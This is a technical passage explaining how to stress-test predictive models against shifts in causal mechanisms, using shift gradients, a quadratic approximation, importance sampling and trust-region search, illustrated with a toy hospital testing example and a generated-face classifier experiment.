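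$$\widehat{\mathrm{SG}}^1 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat\varepsilon_\ell^{(n)}\,\hat\varepsilon_T^{(n)}, \qquad \widehat{\mathrm{SG}}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\hat\varepsilon_\ell^{(n)}\,\big(\hat\varepsilon_T^{(n)}\big)^2$$

For other shift functions, the tester multiplies the residuals by the derivatives in the theorem. For the interaction between two mechanisms, the tester multiplies their T residuals together, multiplies the result by the loss minus its overall mean, and averages over the data. For simplicity, Thams and colleagues fit the regressions and average the residuals on the same data, but they suggest that a tester could fit the regressions on a separate sample.

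The large-sample bias of the gradient estimate is the average product of the errors in the two regressions, so the bias is zero if either regression is correct. The curvature estimate generally requires both to be correct.

For some continuous shifts, the approximation needs less modelling than importance sampling. Under the variance-scaled shift of a Gaussian, the formulas above require only the conditional means of W and of the loss. The importance weight, exp(δ(W − μ(Z)) − ½δ²σ²(Z)), also requires the conditional variance, which can be hard to estimate when W has many dimensions.

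When Z takes only a few values and each value has its own shift parameter, the tester can skip the regressions and work group by group:

$$(\mathrm{SG}^1)_i = P(Z=i)\,\mathrm{cov}(\ell,\,T(W)\mid Z=i), \qquad (\mathrm{SG}^2)_{ii} = P(Z=i)\,\mathrm{cov}(\ell,\,\varepsilon^2\mid Z=i)$$

The other entries of the Hessian for that mechanism are zero, because a record belongs to only one group. In the toy hospital, with δ₀ for the healthy and δ₁ for the sick, the slopes are +0.098 and −0.098 and both curvatures are 0.045, so

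$$\text{error} \approx 0.269 + 0.098\,(\delta_0-\delta_1) + 0.023\,(\delta_0^2+\delta_1^2)$$

For the policy of testing half of each group (δ₀ = 1, δ₁ = −1), this predicts an error of 51%, close to the true 50%.

The appendix by Thams and colleagues gives the same group formulas, but its last displayed formula, for yes/no W and Z, appears to contain a misprint. Each entry starts with p_i, the chance that W = 1 in group i, where it should have an indicator equal to 1 for records in group i and 0 otherwise. Using the formula as printed gives a slope of 0.017 for the healthy patients instead of 0.098.

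The number of quantities to estimate grows quickly with the number of parameters. The face study has 31 parameters, which means 31 slopes and 496 distinct Hessian entries, though many of those entries are zero by construction. With 1,000 images in each validation set, sampling error can be a problem even when the quadratic approximation would be accurate.

### How far to trust the quadratic

Sampling error shrinks with more data, but the error from using a quadratic does not. Let C(δ) be the true curvature of the loss at δ, so that C(0) is the Hessian. For the simple shift in one variable, Thams and colleagues use Taylor's theorem to show that

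$$\big|\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] - \text{quadratic}\big| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|\delta\|^2 \sup_{0\le t\le 1}\big\|C(t\delta)-C(0)\big\|$$

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and the other norm is a matrix's largest eigenvalue in absolute value. The quadratic assumes that the curvature stays the same all the way from 0 to δ, so its error depends on how much the curvature really changes along that path.

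The bound is loose partly because it applies the largest change in curvature to the whole path. In the toy hospital, the bound on the error is 2.5 percentage points at δ = −1, where the actual error is 0.5, and 23 points at δ = −2, where the actual error is 6. The bound is also hard to use in practice because C(tδ) describes distributions from which the tester has no data. Estimating C(tδ) would require going back to importance weights or making further assumptions.

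Thams and colleagues work out the bound for squared-error loss when X is a standard Gaussian input whose mean shifts. Let g(x) be the difference between the best possible prediction at x and the model's prediction. The bound is then proportional to the standard deviation of g(X + tδ)² − g(X)², at the t that makes it largest. If the model is wrong by the same constant everywhere, the bound is zero and the quadratic is exact. The bound becomes loose when the size of the model's error differs greatly between nearby points, as with a model that fits well where data are plentiful and badly just outside that range.

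The paper also derives a bound proportional to δ⁴ by assuming that g² differs between any two points by at most a constant times the squared distance between them. But only a constant function satisfies this for every pair of points, and the quadratic approximation is already exact in that case. A more useful assumption is that g² differs by at most L times the distance, which limits the error to about 0.7·L·|δ|³.

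### Which estimate is noisier

Thams and colleagues compare the variances in an example that can be solved exactly. X is a standard Gaussian whose mean shifts to δ, and the loss is X itself. This loss is unrealistic because it can be negative, but its expected value after the shift is δ. The quadratic approximation is also exact here, so any difference between the methods comes from sampling noise.

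Each record contributes X·exp(δX − δ²/2) to the importance sampling estimate. Squaring this and averaging gives exp(δ²)(1 + 4δ²), and subtracting the squared mean gives

$$n\,\mathrm{var}(\text{importance sampling}) = e^{\delta^2}(1+4\delta^2) - \delta^2$$

where n is the number of records. In the approximation, each record contributes X + δX² + ½δ²X³, which gives

$$n\,\mathrm{var}(\text{approximation}) = 1 + 5\delta^2 + \tfrac{15}{4}\delta^4$$

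The example's formula for the Hessian, E[ℓX²], should be E[ℓX²] − E[ℓ]. Without the second term, even a constant loss would appear to change with δ. The average loss is zero in this example, so omitting the term doesn't bias the estimate, but it does add noise. Including it lowers the estimate's variance to (1 + 4δ² + (5/2)δ⁴)/n.

| n × variance | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling | 2.3 | 12.6 | 924 |
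| Approximation, as printed | 2.5 | 9.75 | 81 |
| Approximation, with the missing term | 2.2 | 7.5 | 57 |

The methods are about equally noisy for a small shift. But at δ = 2, where the true answer is 2, importance sampling with 1,000 records has a standard error of 0.96, compared with 0.28 for the printed approximation and 0.24 for the corrected one.

*Clipping* the largest weights reduces the noise but introduces bias. In another simulation, Thams and colleagues shifted the means of three Gaussian variables and capped the weights at their 99th percentile. When all the relations were linear, which makes the quadratic exact, clipping made importance sampling less variable, though still at least as variable as the quadratic, and moved its median error further from zero. When the relations were nonlinear, all three methods usually underestimated the loss, and clipped importance sampling was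 further off than the quadratic. Unclipped importance sampling with correct weights is right on average, but that average depends on rare samples with very large weights, so a typical sample can still give an estimate that is too low.

Importance sampling works better for yes/no variables. In the next table, testing in the toy hospital becomes progressively rarer. The standard errors assume 1,000 records and known testing rates.

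| δ | True error of the rule | Quadratic | Standard error of importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 31.0% | 31.4% | 2.0 points |
| −2 | 38.9% | 45.1% | 2.9 points |
| −3 | 44.9% | 67.8% | 3.5 points |
| −5 | 49.2% | 140% | 3.9 points |

The true error levels off near 50% as testing disappears, but a quadratic can't level off and eventually predicts an impossible error rate. Thams and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 simulations of the laboratory example. When they shifted the log-odds of testing, importance sampling stayed very close to the true error while the quadratic drifted away. When they shifted the mean age instead, the variance of importance sampling rose sharply.

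The face study shows how this works with many yes/no variables at once. For each length of δ, Thams and colleagues took the shifts that their search had selected in 100 validation sets, estimated the classifier's accuracy with both methods, and generated new images to measure the true accuracy. The averages were:

| Length of δ | True accuracy | Importance sampling | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
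| 2 | 87.4% | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 65.8% | 60.1% |
| 10 | 64.8% | 62.5% | 46.6% |

For shifts of length 2, the two methods are about equally accurate, with typical (root mean square) errors of 0.0191 and 0.0192. At length 10, the quadratic is 18 points too pessimistic, while importance sampling is off by about 2. Searching for a damaging shift is much easier with the quadratic than with the importance weights, so a tester can use the quadratic to find the shift and then importance sampling to estimate its effect. Thams and colleagues found that this combination gave the most reliable estimates at every length they tried.

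### Combining weights with a regression

Statisticians often reduce the noise in weighted estimates by adding a regression. *Doubly robust* estimators do this, and one can adapt the idea to a shift in a single mechanism. Such a shift changes how often each combination of W and Z occurs, but not the average loss for a given combination. The tester can therefore fit a regression m(W, Z) that predicts the loss, average its predictions over the new mechanism, and use the weights only to correct its mistakes:

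$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big[\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[m(W,Z_j)\mid Z_j\big] + w_\delta(W_j,Z_j)\,\big(\ell_j - m(W_j,Z_j)\big)\Big]$$

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) uses an identity of this form to build prediction sets that stay reliable when a model's inputs shift. If the regression is accurate, the residuals are small and large weights do less damage. In the toy hospital, test order and disease status determine the loss exactly, so the residuals are zero and the weights have no effect.

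The regression can matter a lot when the shift is large. In the treatment-effect simulations in *Causal Record Linkage* (2026), weighting failed under a substantial shift in the inputs, while outcome modelling recovered the effect. According to the paper, however, outcome modelling needs a correctly specified model and risks extrapolating beyond the data.

Doubly robust estimators of causal effects converge to the right answer if either the outcome model or the treatment model is correct, as *Causal inference amid missingness-specific independencies and mechanism shifts* (2025) describes. This guarantee doesn't fully carry over to the formula above, because δ changes the log-odds relative to their current values. If the tester wrongly estimates that clinicians test 40% of healthy patients instead of 27%, then δ = −1 describes a policy of testing 20% of them, not 12%. Even a perfect regression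 for the loss would then give the answer for the wrong policy. With the correct testing rates, the estimate is right on average even if the regression is poor, as long as the tester fits the regression on separate data.

*Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) studies how to estimate a model's loss in a target population. For one broad class of shifts, it finds that an estimator generally can't be both fully robust to errors in the fitted models and as precise as theory allows. Subbaswamy and colleagues also use a regression for the expected loss, corrected for its errors, to estimate the loss on the worst-case subpopulation.

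## Searching for the most damaging shift

Once the tester can estimate the loss at any δ, they search for the allowed δ with the highest loss. They can maximize either the importance sampling estimate or the second-order approximation. The approximation is much easier to maximize. In their experiment with faces, Thams and colleagues also found more damaging small shifts with the approximation and predicted the damage from them more accurately.

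### Why the reweighted loss is hard to maximize

With n records from the original distribution, the direct search is

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_\delta(V_j)\,\ell_j$$

The losses ℓ_j are fixed, and only the weights change with δ. The reweighted loss can have several peaks as δ varies, so a search that only moves uphill may stop at a low one. If the function were concave, with a single peak, the tester could reach the top by moving uphill from any starting point.

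This can happen even with one parameter. In a version of the testing example, Thams and colleagues shift everyone's log-odds of a test by the same amount, between −2 and 2. They measure the loss by *cross-entropy*, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. A small increase in testing slightly lowers the loss, a large increase raises it, and a large decrease raises it more. An uphill search that starts near +2 therefore ends at +2, although the worst shift is −2. The quadratic approximation correctly picks −2.

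A tester with one or two parameters can try a grid of values. With ten values per parameter, the grid has 100 combinations for two parameters, but 10³¹ for the 31 parameters in the face study. The tester can't choose each parameter's value separately either, because the mechanisms interact.

Thams and colleagues note that maximizing nonconcave functions is *NP-hard* in general. No known method solves every such problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. A particular stress test may still be easy, since NP-hardness is about the hardest problems in a very broad class. But general-purpose software can't guarantee that the shift it returns is the worst one.

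### Maximizing a quadratic under one limit

The second-order approximation turns the search into

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \lambda} \; \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta^\top g + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where g is the shift gradient, H is the shift Hessian and λ is the greatest length of δ that the tester allows. This is the *trust-region problem*. It takes its name from a family of optimization methods that repeatedly replace a complicated function with a quadratic and trust the quadratic only within a small region. The stress test solves the problem just once, around the original distribution.

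This function usually isn't concave either, because the loss often curves upward in some directions. However, there is a simple way to check that a candidate δ* is the highest point anywhere within the limit. It is the highest point exactly when some number μ ≥ 0 satisfies three conditions:

$$(\mu I - H)\,\delta^* = g, \qquad \mu I - H \text{ has no negative eigenvalue}, \qquad \mu\,(\lambda - \|\delta^*\|) = 0$$

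Here I is the identity matrix. Adding ½μ(λ² − ‖δ‖²) to the quadratic shows why these conditions are enough. This term is never negative within the limit, so the new function is at least as high as the original at every allowed δ. The new function is concave, because the added term cancels all the upward curvature, and by the first condition its peak is at δ*. The third condition makes the added term zero at δ*, so the two functions are equal there. Therefore, no allowed δ can give the original quadratic a higher value than δ* does.

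A suitable μ always exists when there is a single quadratic constraint. Optimization researchers call this *strong duality*. It reduces a search over 31 numbers to a search over one. When μ is above the largest eigenvalue of H, the first condition gives δ = (μI − H)⁻¹g, which gets shorter as μ grows, so the tester adjusts μ until δ has length λ. If the solution lies inside the limit, μ is zero and the quadratic peaks there.

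Sometimes δ stays shorter than λ even as μ falls to the largest eigenvalue. The tester then adds a step in the direction of greatest curvature to bring the length of δ up to λ. Thams and colleagues describe an example with a linear model and squared-error loss, where the shift changes the mean of a set of Gaussian variables from zero. The gradient is zero at the original distribution, so gradient ascent cannot move from there. The loss still rises equally in two opposite directions, and a step of length λ in either is a worst case.

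The guarantee also holds for any other single quadratic constraint, such as one that allows larger shifts in some directions than in others. It doesn't extend to separate limits on each parameter or mechanism. If the loss curves upward in every direction, the worst shift under separate parameter limits is at a corner of the allowed region, and with 31 parameters that region has about 2.1 billion corners. Thams and colleagues' general definition of a robustness set gives each mechanism its own set of allowed values, but their efficient search uses one limit for all mechanisms together.

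### Searching over testing policies

In the toy hospital, δ₀ changes the log-odds of testing for healthy patients and δ₁ changes them for sick ones. The slopes and curvatures calculated earlier give

$$g = (0.0983,\,-0.0983), \qquad H = 0.0454\,I$$

The curvature is the same in every direction, so the worst shift follows the slope. If the size of the shift is limited to λ, the worst shift is δ* = λ(0.707, −0.707). With λ = 1, the conditions hold for μ = 0.184, which is above the curvature of 0.0454.

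| Shift | Healthy tested | Sick tested | Predicted error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| Uniform, length 1: (0.707, 0.707) | 42.7% | 84.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Worst, length 1: (0.707, −0.707) | 42.7% | 57.3% | 43.1% | 42.7% |
| Worst, length 2: (1.414, −1.414) | 60.2% | 39.8% | 63.8% | 60.2% |

The uniform shift also has length 1, but it raises the error by about 2 points, compared with 16 for the worst shift of that length. It changes how often clinicians test without making them much worse at distinguishing sick patients from healthy ones. The worst shift brings the testing rates for sick and healthy patients closer together, and at length 2 clinicians test healthy patients more often than sick ones. The quadratic gives the right direction at both lengths because the problem is symmetric, but at length 2 it overstates the error by almost 4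 points.

The tester can also search for the smallest shift that raises the error to a given level. For an error of 40%, the quadratic gives a shift of length 0.83, and the true length is 0.84. This search may be easier for testers who know what error would be unacceptable but are unsure how large a shift to allow.

The answer changes if the tester uses the other form of the shift function, in which δ₀ applies to everyone and δ₁ is an extra change for the sick. The gradient and Hessian are then

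$$g = (0,\,-0.0983), \qquad H = 0.0454\begin{pmatrix}2 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The curvature now differs between directions, so the worst shift no longer points in the direction of the slope. For λ = 1, the conditions give μ = 0.179 and δ* = (−0.457, −0.889). Under this shift, clinicians test 18.9% of healthy patients and 41.4% of sick patients, both lower than before. The quadratic approximation predicts an error of 40.2%, and the true error is 38.7%.

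One search therefore finds that the most damaging shift is more testing of healthy patients, while the other finds that it is less testing of everyone. The results differ because limiting the length to 1 allows different policies in the two forms. Using the constraint δ₀² + (δ₀ + δ₁)² ≤ 1 in the second form would give the first answer. This is still a single quadratic constraint, so the search is no harder.

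### The experiment with faces

Thams and colleagues test their search most fully in the face study, where the model classifies gender. They chose this task because researchers often use it to study bias in machine learning, and they say they don't endorse it as worthwhile in itself.

They started with CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes/no labels, and used nine of the labels. They trained a *generative adversarial network* (GAN) on these photographs. A GAN learns to generate images by training against a second network that distinguishes real images from generated ones. Their GAN, taken from earlier work called CausalGAN, generates a face with whatever attributes the user requests.

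They then wrote a causal graph for the attributes. Age group and gender have no causes, and both influence baldness, moustaches, lipstick and smiling. Age group influences eyeglasses, age group and smiling influence whether the mouth is open, and age group, gender and smiling influence whether the eyes are narrow. They also chose the probabilities. For example, 62% of older men in their simulated population are bald, compared with 4.7% of older women.

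The classifier was a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network already trained on other pictures. The researchers retrained only its final layer on 12,000 generated faces and used another 2,000 to choose the best version. The classifier received only the image, not the list of attributes. It correctly classified 91.2% of new faces from the original distribution.

For each of the 100 validation sets of 1,000 faces, the researchers searched over the 31 parameters for the worst shift of length at most 2. They did this once with the quadratic search and once by maximizing the importance sampling estimate with a standard solver from SciPy, a library of scientific software. They then measured the classifier's true accuracy under each shift on newly generated faces.

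The shifts found by the quadratic search lowered accuracy by 3.8 points on average, to 87.4%, while those found by importance sampling lowered it by 2.2 points. The quadratic search found the more damaging shift in 96% of the runs and took 0.01 seconds on average, compared with 2.14 seconds for importance sampling. Both are fast enough for a single test, but the difference matters to a tester who repeats the search thousands of times.

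To show what such a shift looks like, the researchers picked the one with the median accuracy among the 100. These were its five largest components:

| Attribute and group | Change in log-odds | Original probability | Shifted probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald, older women | +0.899 | 4.7% | 10.9% |
| Bald, young men | −0.800 | 37.8% | 21.4% |
| Bald, older men | −0.680 | 62.2% | 45.5% |
| Lipstick, young women | −0.618 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
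| Lipstick, older women | −0.543 | 95.3% | 92.1% |

Three of the next five components concern moustaches, which become rarer among men of both age groups and more common among older women. These changes make men and women look more alike, much as the worst testing policy in the toy hospital made sick and healthy patients more alike in how often they got a test. Thams and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on these associations. That seems likely, although a search result can't show directly how a network uses a picture.

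The remaining two of those five components make eyeglasses more common in both age groups, from 40% to 53% among the young and from 50% to 60% among the old. Gender doesn't influence eyeglasses in this graph, so these changes don't remove a useful clue. Glasses may hide other clues around the eyes, or the classifier may have learned an accidental pattern in the generated images.

The researchers also drew 400 random shifts of length 2, and none reduced accuracy as much as this one. This confirms that the search does better than chance, but random shifts are fairly easy to beat because, with 31 parameters, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the most damaging one. A typical random shift has only about 18% of the effect of following the slope.

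### Is 3.8 points a large drop?

The share of misclassified faces rises from 8.8% to 12.6%, about 43% more mistakes, though Thams and colleagues call the drop in accuracy relatively mild. The shift is also fairly small. If a shift of length 2 were spread evenly over the 31 parameters, each log-odds would change by 0.36, enough to move a probability from 50% to 59%. Whether the drop matters depends on the use. Mislabeling a few more faces in a photo album is a nuisance, but a similar increase in missed diagnoses could be serious.

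Larger limits allow much more damaging shifts. At length 8, the shifts from the quadratic search lower accuracy by 23 points on average, to 68.1%. Guessing would give 50% in a population split equally between men and women. It is less clear that a shift this large is plausible, because it could change every log-odds by 1.4, which would move a probability of 50% to 81%.

The classifier and the way the GAN generates faces from given attributes both stay the same, so all the loss of accuracy comes from changing how common each combination of attributes is. A classifier that makes few mistakes on average can still do badly on rare combinations, such as bald older women, and the shift makes some of those combinations more common.

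### What generated faces leave untested

The experiment is a good test of the search because the truth is known, but this also means it avoids several problems that a tester would face with real photographs. The researchers wrote the causal graph, so unlike someone testing a hospital model, they can be sure that the graph is correct and that no hidden attribute influences both the image and the label.

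The GAN may also draw unusual faces badly. CelebA probably contains few photographs of bald women, so the network had little to learn from. If the classifier fails on a generated picture of a bald woman, it may be relying on hair, or the picture may be poor. Either problem lowers the measured accuracy, but only the reliance on hair would also lower accuracy on real photographs of bald women.

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) used a causal model to redraw chest X-rays as if they came from another scanner or from a patient of the other recorded sex, while largely keeping the patient's anatomy. They then compared each classifier's change in performance on these images with its change on real images from the other scanner or sex.

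Generated images can help predict whether a shift will reduce performance, but they can misjudge the size of the drop. For X-ray scanners, they predicted the direction of the change correctly in every case, and the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.93. For recorded sex, the direction was correct in 83% of cases. For mammograms from different scanners, it was correct in 96%, but the correlation was 0.69 and the generated images understated the drop in performance, especially for one scanner.

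This is encouraging for the face experiment, but it tests something slightly different. Stammel and colleagues chose their shifts in advance rather than searching for the worst one. Their shifts also change how an image looks, whereas the face experiment changes only how often each attribute occurs. To change how images look, they trained their generator on images from all the scanners, including those that stood in for new hospitals. A tester with data from only one scanner couldn't do the same.

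### Why the worst estimate is often too bad

When the tester searches for the shift with the highest estimated loss, that estimate tends to be too high, since the search is more likely to pick a shift whose loss is overestimated because of sampling error. This bias doesn't arise when the tester chooses δ in advance. Suppose 100 shifts all produce a true error of 30%, and the tester estimates each one independently with a standard error of 2 points. The highest of the 100 estimates will be about 35% on average.

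The problem gets worse when some estimates are noisier than others. If half of the shifts have a standard error of 1 point and the other half 5 points, the highest estimate averages about 41%, and it almost always comes from the noisier half. Importance sampling creates this situation because its estimates become noisier where the weights are large. A search then tends to move towards shifts that put large weights on a few records the model got wrong.

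In the face experiment, importance sampling predicted an average accuracy of 82.1% for the shifts it selected at length 2, but the true accuracy was 88.9%. The mean absolute error of its predictions was 6.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 when the quadratic was used both to select the shift and to predict its effect.

The SciPy solver did find shifts that looked worse on the 1,000 available faces than those from the quadratic search. Importance sampling estimated an average accuracy of 82.1% under the shifts its own search selected and 86.3% under the quadratic search's shifts. The nonconcave shape of the reweighted loss therefore doesn't explain the failure. The shifts selected using importance sampling looked worse on the available faces but weren't worse on new ones, and a better solver might have made this problem more severe. Thams and colleagues suggest the same explanation and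 compare it to overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in its training data.

The pattern changes for larger shifts:

| Limit on length | True accuracy, quadratic search | True accuracy, importance sampling search | Accuracy that importance sampling predicted for its own shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87.4% | 88.9% | 82.1% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 83.0% | 67.0% |
| 6 | 73.6% | 74.6% | 46.3% |
| 8 | 68.1% | 67.0% | 26.4% |
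| 10 | 64.8% | 59.6% | 13.0% |

For shifts longer than 6, importance sampling finds more damaging shifts than the quadratic approximation does, probably because the quadratic is inaccurate so far from the original distribution. But importance sampling's predictions are too inaccurate to use at these lengths, with an error of 47 points at length 10. A tester interested in large shifts could run both searches and compare the shifts they find on data that neither search has used.

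### How much noise affects the quadratic search

The quadratic search also overstates the damage, though by less. At length 2, it predicted an average drop of 4.9 points, but the true drop was 3.8. A rough calculation suggests that noise in the estimated slopes accounts for most of the gap.

Suppose the classifier's mistakes had nothing to do with any attribute. All 31 true slopes would be zero, but the slopes estimated from 1,000 faces would not be. With the probabilities that Thams and colleagues chose and an error rate of 8.8%, the vector of estimated slopes would typically be about 0.011 long. The search would move a distance of 2 along this vector and predict a drop of 2.2 points for a perfectly robust classifier.

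When the true slopes aren't zero, the noise is mostly at right angles to them, because there are many more wrong directions than right ones. If the worst shift of length 2 truly costs 4.4 points, the predicted drop is

$$\sqrt{4.4^2 + 2.2^2} \approx 4.9 \text{ points}$$

Noise also turns the search away from the worst direction, so the shift it finds lowers performance by only 4.4²/4.9, or about 3.9 points. These figures are close to the 4.9 and 3.8 in the experiment, even though the calculation ignores curvature. The search therefore probably found most of the possible damage, but a tester with only 1,000 records should not take a small predicted drop as evidence of a weakness.

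The noise grows with the number of parameters, so a tester who gives every small group its own parameter to leave nothing out makes the search more likely to find a pattern that isn't there. The tester needs four times as many records to halve the noise.

### Using separate data to check the result

The simplest remedy is to split the records into two parts, using one to find δ and the other to estimate the loss at that δ. Because the second part played no role in choosing δ, importance sampling with correct weights gives an unbiased estimate, and the tester can calculate a standard error in the usual way. If some patients have several records, all of a patient's records should go into the same part.

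Thams and colleagues mention splitting the sample only for fitting the auxiliary regressions, and they don't use it. Their most reliable combination finds the shift with the quadratic and estimates its effect with importance sampling, using the same 1,000 faces for both steps. Its predictions were too pessimistic at every shift length, by 1.1 points at length 2 and 2.3 at length 10. Importance sampling has no such bias for a shift chosen in advance, so reusing the data probably caused it.

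Splitting leaves fewer records for the search, so it finds a slightly less damaging shift. By the rough calculation above, using 500 faces instead of 1,000 would reduce the true damage of the selected shift from about 3.9 points to 3.6. The tester can recover some of the lost precision by swapping the two parts, repeating the procedure and averaging the two estimates. The result is the average damage of two slightly different shifts, so the tester should report both.

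A separate sample estimates the loss at the shift the search found. A worse shift may exist, so on average this estimate is at or below the true worst-case loss. The highest importance sampling estimate on the search data is, on average, at or above the true worst-case loss, provided the solver finds the highest point. Together, the two estimates give a rough range, which in the face experiment at length 2 would put the lowest possible accuracy between 82.1% and 87.4%.

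### Later searches, and tests on real data

Several later methods apply mechanism shifts to real data, but most choose the shifts in advance. *PhysioTRACE* (2026) reweights physiological recordings so that the association between the outcome and the recording's source stays the same, disappears or reverses. This shows how much a model relies on that association, but it involves no search. Leest and colleagues also use real datasets, but they reproduce changes that an operator has already observed.

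Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, come closer to a search. They fitted a causal model to a survey of mental health among technology workers, then used it to simulate new respondents for testing a classifier that predicts whether a person has sought treatment. They imagined that people whose mental health interferes with their work become less likely to seek professional help, and weakened the link between interference and seeking help in 20 steps, by up to 50%.

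They looked for the point at which the classifier's *precision*, the share of its positive predictions that are right, fell below 0.7. Their main estimate was a weakening of about 35%. Over 50 repetitions the average was 33%, with a 95% interval from 21% to 44%. This search reverses the toy hospital question by looking for the smallest shift that does a given amount of damage, but only along a single direction that the researchers chose.

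Sampling noise also affects this kind of search. In one set of results, with 500 simulated people at each step, precision first dropped below 0.7 at a weakening of 15%, then rose to 0.75 at the next step. Taking the first drop as the answer would have made the classifier look much more fragile. In the repetitions, Lafrance and colleagues reduced this problem by requiring three low results in a row. Because their data come from a simulator, they could also have simulated more people at each step. Larger samples would not correct errors in the simulator, which the researchers checked against real data only before any weakening.

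A tester may not know which mechanisms to change, and the number of possible sets of variables grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) looks for changes in particular variables that could explain a drop in performance after it has happened, and it considers only a restricted list of candidates to keep the search manageable. The quadratic search avoids choosing candidates by including every mechanism at once, but it then changes all of them a little, and the result can be hard to interpret.

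When there are few mechanisms, the tester can search every combination of them for the worst shift. The eight attributes in the face study form only 255 combinations, so at 0.01 seconds per search, searching them all would take less than three seconds. The tester could then report the most damaging shift that changes only one or two attributes. Trying many combinations also makes it more likely that a shift looks damaging only because of noise, so using separate data for the final estimate would be even more important.

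Avery, Pendse and Jensen (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Robust Bandit Policies Under Uncertain Causal Mechanisms*, search over many mechanism parameters at once. They evaluate treatment policies (rules for deciding who gets which treatment) instead of predictive models. They say the method of Thams and colleagues doesn't extend to policies because it would require listing every possible treatment for every combination of the causes' values.

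Their alternative models each uncertain variable as the sum of its causes' effects, an intercept and noise. The coefficients, the intercept, and the mean and spread of the noise can each vary within a range. Commercial optimization software then searches for the values that give the policy its worst outcome. The researchers report that this approach evaluates policies more accurately than methods that limit only the statistical distance from the original data, especially when the mechanisms could vary widely.

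This approach needs stronger assumptions about the form of each mechanism than the log-odds shifts do, which allow the original testing rates to depend on the causes in any way. But its ranges can be based on real differences. For one real dataset, Avery and colleagues fitted separate equations to different cities and used the results to set the range of each mechanism. The worst case may still describe a place unlike any of these cities, because it can combine the highest value of one coefficient, from one city, with the lowest value of another, from a different city.

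## Deciding which shifts are plausible

As the search by Avery and colleagues illustrates, limiting each change to values seen somewhere is not enough to make a shift plausible. Only mechanisms that could change should change, the change should have a realistic form and size, and changes in several mechanisms should be able to occur together. A shift can fail any one of these requirements while meeting the rest:

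| Requirement | A shift that fails it | What the tester can adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Only mechanisms that could change do so | A new testing policy makes the patients older | The list of shifting mechanisms |
| The form is realistic | Clinicians test more 61-year-olds and fewer 62-year-olds | The shift function |
| The size is realistic | Testing falls from 50% of patients to 1% | The limit on δ |
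| The changes could occur together | A hospital short of money cuts cheap tests and orders more expensive ones | A limit that links the parameters |

Nobody has a general method for meeting all four. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025), a commentary on methods for training robust models, calls designing practically meaningful sets an open methodological challenge.

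### Which mechanisms change, and in what form

The tester usually starts with domain knowledge, but there is some evidence about which parts of a distribution change in practice. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 172 pairs of distributions from eight tabular datasets. The most common shifts were in P(Y | X), the relation between inputs and outcome, although machine-learning research has concentrated on shifts in the inputs. A tester who lets only the patient mix change may therefore miss the more common kind.

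This finding doesn't show which mechanism changed. A new testing policy, a change in the disease or a change in an unrecorded variable could each shift P(Y | X).

A tester with data from two places can narrow down the cause by comparing similar cases. *FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark for predicting exchanges such as evapotranspiration from ecosystems, fits a model on the training data, reweights the test data to compensate for their different inputs, and measures how much the model's error still rises. Any remaining increase points to a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. In the hospital example, the tester would compare testing rates for patients of the same age and disease status, then repeat the comparison for the other mechanisms.

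An analyst can choose the form of the shift by thinking of an event that could cause it. A shortage of test kits might lower everyone's log-odds of a test by a similar amount, while modeling a guideline for patients over 65 requires a parameter that affects only those patients. If a cheap new test makes clinicians less selective, the gap between the log-odds for sick and healthy patients should shrink. A shift function that nobody can connect to such an event is harder to defend, even if it fits within the size limit.

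### Log-odds, probabilities and testing rates

The scale on which the tester measures a change also affects which changes look small. Thams and colleagues compare two independent yes/no variables with probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.6. Adding 0.1 to both probabilities makes the rare event a thousand times more common, but makes the common one only a sixth more common. The same changes look very different on the log-odds scale:

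| | Rare event | Common event |
|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.0001 | 0.6 |
| After adding 0.1 to the probability | 0.1001 | 0.7 |
| Resulting change in log-odds | 7.0 | 0.44 |
| After adding 0.44 to the original log-odds | 0.00016 | 0.7 |

Thams and colleagues make this comparison and consider the first change implausible for the rare event but reasonable for the common one. The conversion to log-odds is arithmetic added here.

 

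An equal shift in log-odds makes the two somewhat more comparable and always keeps probabilities between 0 and 1.

Equal changes in log-odds aren't always equally plausible, however. An outbreak could easily raise the frequency of an infection from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, which is a change of 2.3 in log-odds. The same change would raise a probability from 60% to 94%. A tester who knows that a rare event can become this much more frequent should allow a larger shift for it than for common events.

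The log-odds scale also affects which variables the search shifts. For a yes/no variable that has no causes and is "yes" with probability p, the slope of the expected loss is p(1 − p) times the difference in average loss between "yes" and "no" records. If two such variables have the same difference in average loss, the slope is 2,400 times steeper for one with p = 0.6 than for one with p = 0.0001. Under a single limit on the length of δ, the search will put almost all of the shift on the more common variable.

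Few clinicians think in log-odds, so the tester needs to translate δ into something they can judge. For a uniform shift in the log-odds of testing, Thams and colleagues prove that the overall testing rate always rises with δ, so each achievable rate corresponds to exactly one value of δ. A clinician can say that testing might fall from 20% to 15%, and the tester can find the matching δ by trying a value, averaging the new testing probabilities over the records, and adjusting.

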